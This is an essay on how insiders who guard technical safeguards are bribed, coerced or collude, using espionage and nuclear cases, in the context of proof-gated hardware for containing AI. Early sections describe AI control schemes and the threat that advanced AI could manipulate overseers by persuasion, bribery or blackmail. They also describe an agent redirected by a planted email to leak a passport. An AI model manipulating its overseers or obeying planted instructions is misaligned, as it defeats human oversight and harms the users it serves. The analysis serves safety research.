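# Bribery, coercion and collusion of insiders who guard technical safeguards: the evidence

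## What do people still control when a machine enforces the rules?

A technical safeguard is a device or program that blocks an action unless set conditions hold. Examples include door locks, baggage scanners, cipher machines and export-licensing systems. People install and repair these safeguards, carry their keys and decide on exceptions. An outsider who cannot get past a safeguard can try to bribe, threaten or persuade one of those people. Court, audit and inspection records describe such cases in intelligence services, nuclear plants, banks, prisons, ports, airports and lotteries. The subject now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) too, because some researchers want to contain powerful AI systems with hardware that acts only after it has checked a mathematical proof, and people will write the rules for that hardware and maintain it.

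A bank vault illustrates most of the terms used here. The steel door, with its combination lock and timer, is the safeguard. An insider is anyone with authorised access to the safeguard, its keys, its records or the thing it protects. That includes the manager who knows the combination, the technician who services the lock, the clerk who keeps the log of openings and the cashier who handles the banknotes. A key-holder is an insider whose credential, signature or physical key the safeguard accepts. A technician who services the lock without knowing the combination is an insider but not a key-holder. Many vaults also have an override, which is an authorised way for people to make a safeguard permit what it would otherwise block, or to switch it off. An example is an emergency code for a jammed timer.

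Bribery means giving an insider money or some other benefit for misusing access. Coercion means using threats or force to make an insider misuse it. A bank can make both harder with two-person control (also called dual control or the four-eyes principle), which requires two authorised people for an action. For example, each might know only half the combination to a vault. Collusion, in which two or more insiders agree to beat a control meant to make them check each other, defeats this rule. Threshold approval is the general form of the rule, in which any k of n key-holders must approve. With k = 3 and n = 5, the vault can still be opened if one key-holder is ill and another refuses, but any three who agree can also open it for a thief. In all these cases the lock works correctly, because it checks the numbers entered and they are right.

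### A machine that checks proofs

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed a much stricter kind of lock, the proof-gated system. They start from the premise that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false theorem. People write a specification, a formal statement of what a device may do. Whoever wants the device to act, perhaps an AI system that has just designed a molecule, must supply a proof that the action meets the specification. Secure hardware checks the proof and lets the device act only if the proof is valid.

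The scheme depends on proofs being easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, so the search can be very hard, but a checker only has to go through the steps of one proof. Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for the Metamath proof language that takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. People can therefore leave the search to an AI system they distrust, because they need to understand only the specification and the checker. The computer scientist George Necula had worked out the software version in the late 1990s, called proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that it is safe to run.

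Tegmark and Omohundro call secure hardware a "provable contract" if it checks compliance with a formal specification before it permits a physical action. They had drones, robots, AI chips and factories in mind. A provable meta-contract is the same kind of hardware, but it governs how people create or change other contracts. It might fix a voting procedure for amendments, or require every contract to obey local law. They suggested that a meta-contract at the top level could set out basic human values that all the others must satisfy.

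*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), co-authored by Tegmark and Omohundro among others, splits the guarantee such a proof would provide into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model.

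A safety proof of this kind holds only relative to a world model, which may be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proven safe over n steps deserves confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and n at a thousand, that minimum is about 37 per cent. Such an ε is also easier to defend for accidents than for bribes, since a bribed insider fails on exactly the order somebody paid for. Dalrymple and colleagues reply to sceptics that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and that using a world model at least puts them in writing. That seems right, though a written assumption can still be false. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists this family of methods as a research direction and describes formally guaranteed world models as still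 challenging to construct.

In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) present a software version of the gate, built for AI agents that spend money and send documents on someone's behalf. In their running example, a travel agency's AI agent books a trip for a family under three clauses: spend at most 2,000 euros, send the passport only to the designated consulate, and book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10. Each time the agent wants to use a tool, it must attach a proof that the clauses will hold throughout. A program called the Airlock determines which statement needs proving, so the agent cannot substitute an easier one. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission and later, after reading a planted email, tries to send the passport to a stranger. Both requests fail because no valid proof exists, and the check requires no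 information about the agent's motives.

Ciliberto and colleagues are unusually explicit about what their proof does not cover. They sort the supporting conditions by how the parties handle them: the parties prove some, assign some to a named party, only make some less likely to fail, and accept others as a risk. Ciliberto and colleagues would assign the restriction on using payment credentials to a named party. If that party is a payment company, whether it keeps its promise depends on the employees who can access the credentials.

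### One DNA synthesiser, from factory to scrap

Tegmark and Omohundro name DNA synthesisers among the devices that should run only with a proof of safety. A benchtop synthesiser is about the size of a small fridge. Its computer takes in a genetic sequence and directs a liquid handler that builds the strand. According to the Institute for Progress' *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (2024), a model DNA Script released in 2021 costs $292,000 and makes strands of up to 120 base pairs, too short to help immediately in assembling a whole genome. Forecasters consulted for the paper expected machines that can make strands of 5,000 base pairs around September 2028.

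No such machine is fully proof-gated, but an existing gate, SecureDNA, suggests which people would be involved if one were. Launched in late 2022, SecureDNA compares each order with a database of hazardous sequences while keeping both the order and the database secret. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) describes its roles: the customer, the synthesiser, a curator who fills the hazard database, a biosafety officer who grants exemptions, and the SecureDNA Foundation, which as administrator issues certificates and releases software. If a proof checker were added to this arrangement, people would still make six kinds of decision: writing the specification, enrolling keys, installing and repairing hardware, approving updates, using an override, and doing the task by hand on other equipment.

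Someone must first write the specification, which defines what the machine must not make. Tegmark and Omohundro deliberately leave this job to people, with AI help to catch omissions. For DNA, Dalrymple and colleagues would reject sequences usable for making pathogens or toxic chemicals and accept those that serve human health, with the estimated risk of harm below a conservative bound that people choose. A correct proof guarantees that the machine applies the definition as written, so the proof would still be valid if a curator left something out, by mistake or for money.

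Honest mistakes in writing the rules are probably more common than deliberate ones. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies on verifying the plans of AI agents, found that when researchers translate ordinary language into formal specifications, the results are mostly well formed but often wrong in meaning, so verification based on them risks false assurance. Ciliberto and colleagues imagine a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. The agent can satisfy every clause and still deliver a useless trip. An omission that someone was bribed to make would look just like one of these mistakes.

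The machine needs an identity when it leaves the factory, and so do the people who will use it. SecureDNA has three separate chains of certificates: one for synthesisers, one for the servers that do the screening, and one for customers with exemptions. Each certificate ties a name to a cryptographic key and has a start date, an end date and a signature from the level above. Checking the signatures and dates protects against forged or expired certificates, but it can't establish whether the registrar enrolled the right party or whether the person holding the key is acting freely. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices* recommends that manufacturers rigorously screen everyone who wants to buy or use a machine, which leaves the judgement to a person. SecureDNA does split the secret key behind its database among several servers, a form of threshold approval between machines,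 but the certificates all trace back to the Foundation, which Sherman and colleagues call the "singular root of trust".

Technicians also have to install the machine and eventually repair it. Tegmark and Omohundro want sensors that detect tampering and erase the cryptographic keys (engineers call this zeroisation), and in some cases fuses that disable the hardware or a mechanism that destroys dangerous material inside. They concede that an attacker could trigger these defences just to put a machine out of action. An authorised technician has to open the case, as a thief would, so the device must either treat every repair as an attack or accept a credential that authorises the repair, and whoever holds that credential becomes a key-holder. A proof about the hardware applies to the actual machine only if the machine still matches the design that the engineers modelled. Dalrymple and colleagues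 note that attackers have broken formally verified systems by interfering with the hardware they run on.

The rules have to change while the machine is running, because biologists keep identifying new hazards. In 2023 guidance, the US Department of Health and Human Services called for screening against regularly updated databases. The meta-contract can guarantee that an update takes effect only with, say, five valid signatures out of seven, and that nobody skips the vote, but it cannot detect whether the signers were bribed.

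The override in this setting is the exemption. Researchers who develop vaccines have good reasons to order dangerous sequences, and SecureDNA's biosafety officers can grant them a token that permits it. A correct proof can establish that the token is genuine, in date and valid for the sequence in question. Whether the officer should have issued it is another matter. In principle a proof could allow for a corrupt officer: Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling a person as a whole set of possible behaviours and requiring the specification to hold for every one of them. But a specification that says "make this if an officer signs" holds when a bribed officer signs. One that held regardless of the signature would leave the officer with nothing to decide. (Whether overrides of this kind undo the guarantee altogether is in dispute.)

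Automated enforcement makes some insiders less useful to bribe. For a laboratory with no internet connection, a central server can first screen an order and return a certificate for that particular sequence, tied to a hardware token that a person carries in by hand. The Institute for Progress describes this arrangement, and SecureDNA has already put it into use. A bribed courier could lose the token or deliver it late, but he could not turn permission for one sequence into permission for another. Bribing him would therefore achieve much less than bribing a guard who could approve orders at his own discretion.

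People can bypass a machine's safeguards without defeating the proof by doing the task on other equipment. SecureDNA binds only the machines and laboratories that take part, and manufacturers have sold simpler synthesisers since the 1980s. When the Institute for Progress surveyed the rules in December 2024, export controls were the only laws that applied specifically to benchtop machines, and everything else was voluntary guidance. That guidance included the 2023 federal framework, which stressed limiting access to authorised staff and keeping records of what a machine had made, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*. Tegmark and Omohundro recognise the gap and call for a global standard that all sufficiently powerful hardware must meet. Until one exists, strengthening one control may cause displacement,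 in which corruption moves to a weaker point.

People also control how a machine is retired. Certificates expire automatically, and Tegmark and Omohundro suggest giving programs a built-in expiry date, enforced by a clock in the secure hardware. But someone must still remove the machine from the register and make sure it is scrapped rather than sold.

### The people who remain

Tegmark and Omohundro treat the corruptibility of people as a reason to have machines enforce rules. Their example is nuclear launch, where military personnel carry out rules written in classified manuals. They expect advanced AI systems to be able to manipulate such people "via e.g. persuasion, bribery or blackmail", and they add that giving a small group too much power makes its members targets. They do not want to give that power to an AI system either, so they propose provable contracts in secure hardware, with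 precise conditions for each possible action.

This could be an improvement for the launch crew. An officer who cannot launch outside the conditions is hardly worth blackmailing, and amending the conditions can take months and require many signatures, whereas a crew might have only minutes. But the remedy also creates new small groups of people who enrol the keys, sign the updates and service the vault-like box that houses the checker. If there are fewer of them than before, each is worth more to a briber. Tegmark and Omohundro partly acknowledge this in their list of unsolved problems, where they call for "provably compliant governance" and warn that no amount of technical work will suffice if the first company to build a superintelligent system can capture its national government.

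The case for proof-gated machines therefore depends partly on how reliable the remaining people are, which no proof can establish. We could largely judge that from two quantities. The compromise rate is the share of insiders, or of guarded transactions, corrupted in a stated period. The detection rate is the share of real compromises that investigators discover and record. Proof-gated synthesisers have no service record from which to estimate either rate, so the figures have to come from older safeguards, where bribery has a long history and some cases have reached court.

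## How have cleared employees got secrets past access controls?

Before a government lets someone handle secrets, investigators look into the person's past and officials decide whether to grant a security clearance. A cleared employee may then see only what the job requires, a rule known as need to know, while safes, guards and passwords keep everyone else out. The record of Americans who got round these controls is unusually full. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) counts 209 people known to have committed espionage or related offences. Herbig wrote it for PERSEREC, a research centre that the US Defense Department founded in 1986 because of a spy ring led by John Walker, a Navy radioman.

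### The Navy's cipher keys

Walker sold the Soviet Union the settings for the US Navy's cipher machines. A cipher machine scrambles a message so that only a machine with matching settings can read it. In *United States v. Whitworth* (1988), an appeal by one of Walker's recruits, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit divided such a system into the "logic" (a mathematical coding formula) and the keying material (the cards, tapes or printed lists that change the settings every day).

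Suppose, in a simplified example, the machine moves each letter forward through the alphabet, and a key list gives the number of places for each letter of the day's messages. With the key 3, 1, 4, the word SUB becomes VVF. Someone who steals only the machine learns just that letters move, but with the list as well they can read everything sent that day. Real machines were far more complicated, but they depended on the key in the same way.

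In January 1968 North Korea captured the spy ship USS *Pueblo* with a KW-7 aboard, the cipher machine that US forces used most widely. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute reports that the services had always assumed the Soviets couldn't read American traffic without the key lists, even if they had the machines. But Walker had given the Soviets a KW-7 key list earlier that month.

He had started the previous October. According to USNI News' *The Navy's Biggest Betrayal* (2014), he was then a watch officer at the Atlantic submarine headquarters in Norfolk, Virginia, and was short of cash because his bar was failing. He photocopied a document at work, drove to Washington the next day and walked into the Soviet embassy. His papers included the following month's settings for another machine, the KL-47. The KGB station chief compared them with documents from another spy, decided they were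 genuine and paid him a few thousand dollars.

Walker held a top secret cryptographic clearance, and his job involved handling such papers. At Norfolk he also had courier status, which let him carry documents from headquarters to his room, where he photographed them. *John Walker and the Fleet Broadcasting System* (Schneier, 2009) points to a thesis by Laura Heath, a US Army major, on why the Navy's defences failed so completely against one sailor. Heath found that far too many people could reach the keys, and that the auditing could not have detected illicit copying even in theory. A key list can be photographed and returned to the safe, so a custodian who counts the lists finds none missing.

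Walker later claimed that he had mostly supplied old key lists, which the Navy guarded much less carefully. Few commentators believe him. Even if he was telling the truth, anyone with a receiver can record radio messages and decipher them when the key turns up, so an expired list is still worth buying. (Keys that authorise actions are different in this respect. An expired certificate for a DNA synthesiser should authorise nothing.)

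When Walker's own access became less convenient, he found other people who had access. He met Jerry Whitworth in 1970 at a Navy school in San Diego, where Walker was chief instructor, and they became best friends. In September 1974, Walker made what he called his "sales pitch" to Whitworth in a San Diego restaurant. He offered him half the proceeds and suggested that the buyers were allied countries such as Israel, or a private publisher of naval reference books. Whitworth had left the Navy by then, and he rejoined in order to steal secrets.

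Over the next nine years Whitworth held posts with access to cipher material. On the supply ship *Niagara Falls* he was custodian of keying material for several ships. At the naval air station in Alameda, California, it was harder to photograph documents indoors, so the Soviets paid for a van where he could photograph them in the car park. He received $332,000 in all, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Radioman's Sentence for Espionage Is Upheld*.

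Walker also brought in his brother Arthur, who owed him money and worked for a defence contractor, and his son Michael, who copied more than 1,500 documents aboard the carrier *Nimitz*. He tried and failed to recruit his daughter Laura. The KGB had warned him from the start to tell his family nothing, and it denounced the recruitment of Whitworth when it found out.

The KGB was right to worry. Walker's wife Barbara had found a bag of classified documents within a year of his first visit to the embassy. She did not report him to the FBI until November 1984, after they had divorced. The agent who interviewed her noted that she was drinking, judged her allegation not worth pursuing and filed the report. A month later a supervisor noticed it during a routine check of inactive files and sent it to Norfolk. The FBI arrested Walker in May 1985, nearly 18 years after he began spying, and he received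 a life sentence. Counterintelligence officers had apparently not suspected him before Barbara's tip. Whitworth had written anonymously to the FBI in 1984, offering to talk, but agents could not identify him.

### Administrators who could read everything

Edward Snowden had access to classified documents through his work as a system administrator for contractors to the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service. Administrators maintain servers and user accounts, and the privileges they need for that work can also let them open files they have no reason to read. Snowden copied a large number of classified documents, apparently over many months, and gave them to journalists, who published the first stories in June 2013. He named himself as the source within days and said he wanted the public to know how much surveillance the NSA was carrying out. US prosecutors charged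 him that month, but he has lived in Russia ever since, so no trial has tested the evidence on exactly how he did it. Soon after the leaks, the NSA's director told Congress that the agency was introducing two-person control for system administrators.

Ten years later Jack Teixeira, a junior airman who maintained computers for an intelligence unit of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had similar access. He held a top-level clearance, and his maintenance work gave him access to JWICS, a network for top secret intelligence. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) points out that such staff need to get into the system but do not need to read the intelligence on it. Some of his colleagues, however, assumed that a clearance and an account entitled people to read whatever they could find. On night shifts a crew of three was alone in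 the building, mainly watching the air conditioning and answering the phones, and any of them could print large quantities of intelligence without anyone noticing.

The FBI believes that Teixeira began posting secrets to an online chat group in February 2022, first as rewritten text and from about January 2023 as photographs of documents he had taken home. Colleagues noticed some of what he was doing at work:

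- In July or August 2022 someone saw him viewing intelligence and told his supervisor. Nobody made a written record.
- On 15 September a colleague saw him copying from intelligence products on to a sticky note. He was told to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he did.
- On 25 October he asked, and tried to answer, such detailed questions at a briefing that leaders queried his sources. He received an order to stop his "deep dives".
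- On 30 January 2023 a colleague saw him viewing intelligence again. This time security officials did hear about it, in a heavily toned-down version.

The Inspector General found that three people in his unit intentionally failed to report what they knew, although they understood their duty to do so. Some members feared that security officials would "overreact". The unit had encouraged its computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why the network mattered.

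The FBI arrested Teixeira in April 2023, about 14 months after the first suspected post. He pleaded guilty the following year and received a 15-year sentence. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people, according to CBS News' *Air Force watchdog finds alleged Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira's unit "failed"*. The Inspector General thought proper reporting would probably have ended the leak several months earlier. It couldn't have prevented the leak, because Teixeira had apparently been posting for about five months before anyone noticed anything. The Inspector General left Teixeira's motive to the criminal investigators. Nobody is known to have paid him, and he posted to a group that chatted about wars, so he seems most likely to have wanted to impress them.

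### An executive with exploits to sell

In a more recent case, the thief was Peter Williams, general manager of Trenchant, a unit of the defence contractor L3Harris that developed exploits (programs that use software flaws to break into computers). According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*, over three years he stole at least eight components that the company was supposed to sell only to the US government and select allies. He sold them to a Russian broker that advertises the Russian government as a customer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* reports that he also agreed to provide paid support after the sale.

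Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million, along with cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months for selling stolen cyber-exploit trade secrets* (2026). He admitted costing his employer an estimated $35 million. His motive seems to have been money. Copying software, like photographing a key list, leaves the original in place, and the company relied on managers like him to restrict who could buy it.

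### Money, loyalty and status

Walker and Williams appear to have acted for money, Snowden for ideology and Teixeira for status, but motives are hard to establish because much of the evidence is what offenders say after their arrest. In his memoir, Walker called the Cold War a "farce" and gave his spying a political purpose, but in 1967 he had impressed the KGB station chief by saying nothing about communism and treating the matter as business. Herbig prefers evidence from the time of the crime where it exists, and admits that ranking one person's motives is subjective.

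With that caution, her data can be used to compare three groups of people, sorted by when they began. "Divided loyalties" means putting another country or a cause before the United States. "Ingratiation" means wanting to please someone.

| | 1947–1979 | 1980–1989 | 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Main motive: money | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Main motive: divided loyalties | 22% | 18% | 35% |
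| Main motive: disgruntlement | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| Main motive: ingratiation | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| Main motive: coercion | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Main motive: recognition | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| No clearance when they began | 18% | 28% | 43% |

Volunteers outnumber recruits in every period, by 120 to 87 overall. Foreign intelligence services recruited 57 of those 87, and friends or relatives recruited the other 30, as Walker did with Whitworth and his own family. Training employees to recognise an approach by a foreign agent therefore addresses little more than a quarter of the known cases.

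Money peaked as a motive in the 1980s largely because of young enlisted men who offered secrets for sale and usually failed. The authorities intercepted 39 per cent of the 1980s group before they had passed anything on. Spying has seldom paid well. Only four people in the data, including Walker, made a million dollars, and none of them started after 1990.

The later rise in divided loyalties is probably real, but some of it reflects a wider definition of espionage. Herbig's data now include more leakers, unregistered foreign agents and people who broke export-control laws. Earlier studies would not have counted all of them as spies.

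Recognition was the main motive for only two of the 209 people in the table, but it matters more as a secondary motive. When Herbig counts every motive a person had, recognition rises from 2 per cent of motives in the earliest group to 13 per cent in the latest, and ingratiation from 6 to 16 per cent. In the latest group, the two together slightly exceed money, which accounts for 28 per cent. The case of Gregg Bergersen, a Pentagon weapons analyst, shows how these motives can mix. A businessman named Tai Shen Kuo befriended him, paid for his gambling in Las Vegas and promised him a partnership in a consulting firm. Kuo said that Bergersen's information was going to Taiwan, but it went to China. Walker had told Whitworth a similar lie about friendly buyers, presumably because such a lie makes it easier to start handing over secrets.

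Coercion was the main motive for only five people, all of whom began before 1980. This is mildly reassuring for anyone designing a safeguard, but I would be cautious about it because the data would not include an employee who reported a threat at once, or one who gave in and was never discovered.

### Vetting at entry

Walker passed his vetting, including a psychological screening for people who work near nuclear weapons, and his efficiency reports were all excellent. There may have been nothing to find, since his money troubles came years later. He was already a spy when his clearance was due for renewal, and he forged the papers. An entry check cannot detect a motive that develops later, which is the argument for repeating it.

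Others were already compromised when they applied. Whitworth had agreed to steal Navy secrets before he rejoined the service. Kendall Myers agreed to spy for Cuba, whose intelligence service told him to look for a job in Washington with access to secrets. The State Department hired him and eventually gave him a Top Secret clearance, and he and his wife spied for three decades. James Fondren, a retired Air Force officer, was being paid to write papers for Kuo's Chinese contact before he returned to government in 2001 and regained his Top Secret clearance.

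Teixeira's background check turned up negative information. Officials weighed it and cleared him anyway, and nobody passed it on to his unit. The Inspector General thought Teixeira's superiors might have acted faster on the later warnings if they had known.

A clearance check also covers only the applicant. Of the 62 people in Herbig's data who held no clearance when they began, 21 worked with an accomplice who had access. Walker depended on such accomplices after he retired in 1976.

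These cases do not show that vetting is useless, because they include only the spies it missed, not the applicants it turned away or deterred. The 209 cases also cannot give a rate of espionage per cleared employee without a count of cleared employees. For instance, contractors' share of known spies rose from 12 per cent in the earliest group to 21 per cent in the latest, but Herbig thinks this probably reflects the government's hiring of more contractors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. If so, contractors may be no less trustworthy than before.

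The data also omit undetected spies. The share who spied for five years or more fell from 37 per cent in the earliest group to 26 per cent and then 18 per cent, which Herbig finds heartening, but some of that fall would appear even if spies had become no easier to catch. Someone who began in 2012 could not have reached five years by 2015, and anyone from the 1990s who is still undetected is missing. Walker is in the data largely because a supervisor reread a closed file. Marta Velazquez, a US government lawyer whom Cuba recruited in 1983, became publicly known as a spy only in 2013.

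## How have insiders stolen nuclear material or sabotaged nuclear plants?

Insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known, according to Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014). Bunn and Sagan see "every reason to believe" that insiders were behind the remaining thefts too, because in those cases someone covertly took bulk material, such as powder, and no plant noticed the loss. A burglar would presumably have cut a fence or set off an alarm, whereas someone who handles the powder every day can take a little without doing either.

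The number of cases is small. Potter and Sokova (2002), in *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS*, listed 18 serious incidents from 1991 to 2001 involving plutonium or highly enriched uranium (HEU) linked to the former Soviet Union. HEU is uranium in which at least 20 per cent of the atoms are uranium-235, the isotope bomb-makers need. In 12 of the 18 incidents, they give the material's origin as unconfirmed or unknown, which makes it hard to identify who took it. Bunn and Sagan's claim covers the whole world and a longer period, so it may rest on more cases, but they give no count.

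Even the better-known cases involve some guesswork. Potter and Sokova write that in most of the ten incidents from 1992 to 1995, the thief was an employee acting alone. But they couldn't confirm where the material came from in five of the ten, so they must have inferred where at least one of these employees worked. Another incident doesn't fit Bunn and Sagan's reasoning well. About 2 kg of HEU vanished from an institute in Sukhumi, Georgia, some time between 1992 and 1997. There had been fighting in the area, and when Russian inspectors eventually got back in, they found the institute abandoned, so almost anyone could have taken the uranium.

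The 18 cases are also a selected sample, because they include only thefts that were discovered. Several came to light because the seller approached an undercover agent or because police were investigating something else. Detection of this kind catches amateurs who have no buyer. A ring of employees with a customer waiting might never appear on the list, and neither might a skilled burglar who left no trace, whom Bunn and Sagan would infer was an insider anyway. But an armed robbery at a nuclear site would be hard to miss, so the lack of successful ones is still evidence that outsiders need help.

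The closest case to such a robbery was at Pelindaba, a South African research site that stores bomb-grade uranium. Two armed groups raided it in November 2007 and fled after shooting a fireman who had struggled with them. US officials told the Center for Public Integrity, an American investigative newsroom, that one or more insiders had helped. The raiders knew the site's electronic security well and came on a night when the usual supervisor was away. According to a 2012 US government fact sheet cited by the same newsroom, insiders were involved in "almost all" known thefts. This wording is more cautious than Bunn and Sagan's claim and seems safer. Neither version gives the share of nuclear workers who steal.

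### A theft within the permitted loss

The best-documented theft took place in 1992 at Luch, a research institute in Podolsk, near Moscow. Leonid Smirnov, a chemical engineer, had worked there for more than 25 years. He weighed highly enriched uranium (HEU), kept the records and handed it out to research teams. That year Russian prices rose much faster than his pay. In a 1996 Frontline interview, titled *Yuri Smirnov* although his first name is Leonid, he said he had read a newspaper article about people who stole 1,200 grams of uranium and decided to do the same. He hoped to sell it for about $500, two years' salary, and buy a refrigerator and a gas stove.

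A plant that processes uranium powder never gets all of it back, because some spills and some sticks in the pipes. Accountants add the period's arrivals to the opening stock, subtract what left and what remains, and record the difference as a loss. They investigate only if the loss exceeds an allowance. At Luch the allowance was 3 per cent. Camp, an insider-threat specialist at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, considers this unusually high in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*. Smirnov had noticed that a neat worker lost less than 3 per cent, and that he could keep the difference, about 1 per cent a month.

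Suppose 40 kg of uranium went through the laboratory each month. The allowance would be 1,200 grams. If a careful worker really lost only 800 grams, he could pocket 400 and the books would show a loss of 1,200, which is permitted. After four months he would have 1.6 kg. Smirnov actually took 1,538 grams, in 25 to 30 removals of roughly 50 to 60 grams each. (I chose 40 kg to fit his recollection of 1 per cent a month. Camp takes the 1 per cent to be his total haul as a share of the facility's material.)

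A check of this kind misses a steady theft as long as the thief stays under the limit, and the limit rises with the amount of material. In the example, the plant could lose more than 14 kg a year without anyone asking why. Bunn and Sagan describe 18.5 kg of HEU as potentially enough for a bomb. Camp points out that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear watchdog, recommends that plants consider the quantity needed for a weapon when they set the limit.

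Luch had little else to stop Smirnov. He did the weighing himself, and colleagues never questioned his working alone with HEU. The exits had no radiation detectors, and nobody searched bags. Unlike Walker's key lists, which were still in the safe when the custodian counted them, the uranium Smirnov stole was missing, but nobody at the plant noticed until his arrest, according to PBS's *Leonid Smirnov* (2003).

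Police arrested Smirnov at Podolsk railway station in October 1992, when he was on his way to Moscow to look for a buyer for the uranium. He said the police were after some neighbours he had stopped to greet, who had stolen batteries from their factory. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* says police suspected Smirnov himself of stealing equipment. In both accounts, they found the uranium by accident. A court convicted him in March 1993 and gave him three years' probation.

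Nobody had bribed or threatened Smirnov, and vetting when he was hired could hardly have shown that hyperinflation would later lead a loyal employee to steal. A second person at the scales might have stopped him, unless the two had colluded. In December 1998 Russia's security service announced that it had foiled an attempt at a larger theft, of 18.5 kg of material, by a group of workers at a nuclear facility in the Chelyabinsk region. A ministry official later confirmed that the material was HEU. Yet Bunn and Sagan report a survey of nuclear security experts from most of the countries that hold weapons-usable material, in which none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat, though most rated a single insider as one.

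### Two saboteurs, one of them unknown

A saboteur, unlike a thief, doesn't have to carry anything out of the plant or find a buyer. Bunn and Sagan mention a study in which the US nuclear regulator counted 32 possibly deliberate acts of damage at 24 American reactors and construction sites between 1974 and 1980, and attributed most of them to insiders.

The most destructive known case took place in December 1982 at Koeberg, a two-reactor plant near Cape Town. Rodney Wilkinson, an opponent of apartheid, had joined a commune near the construction site and taken a labouring job at the plant when money ran short. He spent months obtaining a copy of the plant's blueprints, then took it to Zimbabwe to give to Mac Maharaj of the African National Congress (ANC). Wilkinson assumed that the ANC would send a trained saboteur, but Maharaj asked him to carry out the sabotage himself because he had a better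 chance than anyone else of reaching the vulnerable parts of the plant.

An attack in France the same year supports Maharaj's view. A Swiss activist fired five rocket-propelled grenades at an unfinished reactor from outside. Two hit the plant and caused minor damage.

Wilkinson returned to Koeberg and got a job mapping its pipes, which took him into some of the most sensitive areas. He told the Center for Public Integrity that no one ran a background check. He also sometimes denounced the government over drinks at the site bar, and no one acted on it. He rehearsed by bringing in bottles of whisky, then carried in four mines, one a day. Friday 17 December was his last day at work, and his colleagues had thrown him a farewell party. That day he set the timers for Saturday and left the country.

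All four mines exploded over the next two days, and nobody was hurt. The ANC had wanted to strike before the reactors held radioactive fuel. The Center for Public Integrity puts the damage at $519 million and the delay to the plant's opening at a year and a half. Camp gives the cost as 500 million rand, a similar amount, since a rand was then worth nearly a dollar. The police never suspected Wilkinson, he thinks because he was white. Most of the details come from Wilkinson's own account, given decades later, though Maharaj confirmed his part in the attack and South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission granted him amnesty in 1999.

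On 5 August 2014, someone still unidentified opened a valve by hand at Doel 4, a Belgian reactor near Antwerp, and drained 65,000 litres of lubricating oil from the steam turbine. The valve was designed to let staff quickly empty the oil into a reservoir if there was a fire. The reactor shut down automatically, but the loss of oil wrecked the turbine. The turbine is in the non-nuclear part of the plant, and Belgium's nuclear regulator found no effect on the safety of workers or the public. The valve was undamaged, and the regulator described the cause as probably a "voluntary manual intervention", according to World Nuclear News' *Doel 4 shuts down after worker action* (2014).

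Six hundred people worked on the repair, and the plant restarted on 19 December, 136 days later. At full output, a reactor of that size would have produced about 3.4 terawatt-hours of electricity in that time.

The Brussels Times' *Enquiry into nuclear plant sabotage comes to no conclusion* reports that investigators concluded an employee or subcontractor with a legitimate reason to be in the area had opened the valve. There were no cameras near the valve, and investigators found the badge system inadequate. A witness had seen an unknown man in dark clothing and glasses or safety goggles. Investigators also found other suspicious acts, including locks filled with glue. After seven years the investigating magistrate closed the inquiry without charging anyone. He had noted objections against certain people, and prosecutors still had to decide whether to seek a trial. Electrabel, the operator,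 regrets in *Doel 4* that nobody could identify the person responsible.

The evidence that Doel was an inside job is similar to Bunn and Sagan's evidence about the unexplained thefts. In both cases, the access required suggests an insider but doesn't show which one. Because the Doel saboteur hasn't been identified, the motive is also unknown. The saboteur may have had a grievance or a political cause, or may have taken money from someone.

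Electrabel made several changes afterwards:

- It introduced two-person control for strategic areas.
- It greatly increased the number of cameras.
- It put extra locks on major installations.
- It closed some areas to staff and tightened access checks elsewhere.
- It gave all staff further instruction in security.

Most of these measures make it harder to be alone and unobserved beside important equipment. No one can tell from a single plant whether they have prevented anything.

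### Thousands of incidents, but no insider rate

Few cases are well understood, so the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database seems the obvious place to look for a rate. Totals the agency published in March 2026 show that member states reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, of which 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, according to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026). Almost 55 per cent of the thefts happened during authorised transport.

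Most of the incidents had little to do with nuclear bombs. Only 14 per cent involved nuclear material such as uranium or plutonium, according to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026). The rest involved items such as medical and industrial radiation sources or contaminated scrap metal. The IAEA judged that 359 incidents, nearly 8 per cent, were probably connected with trafficking or malicious use.

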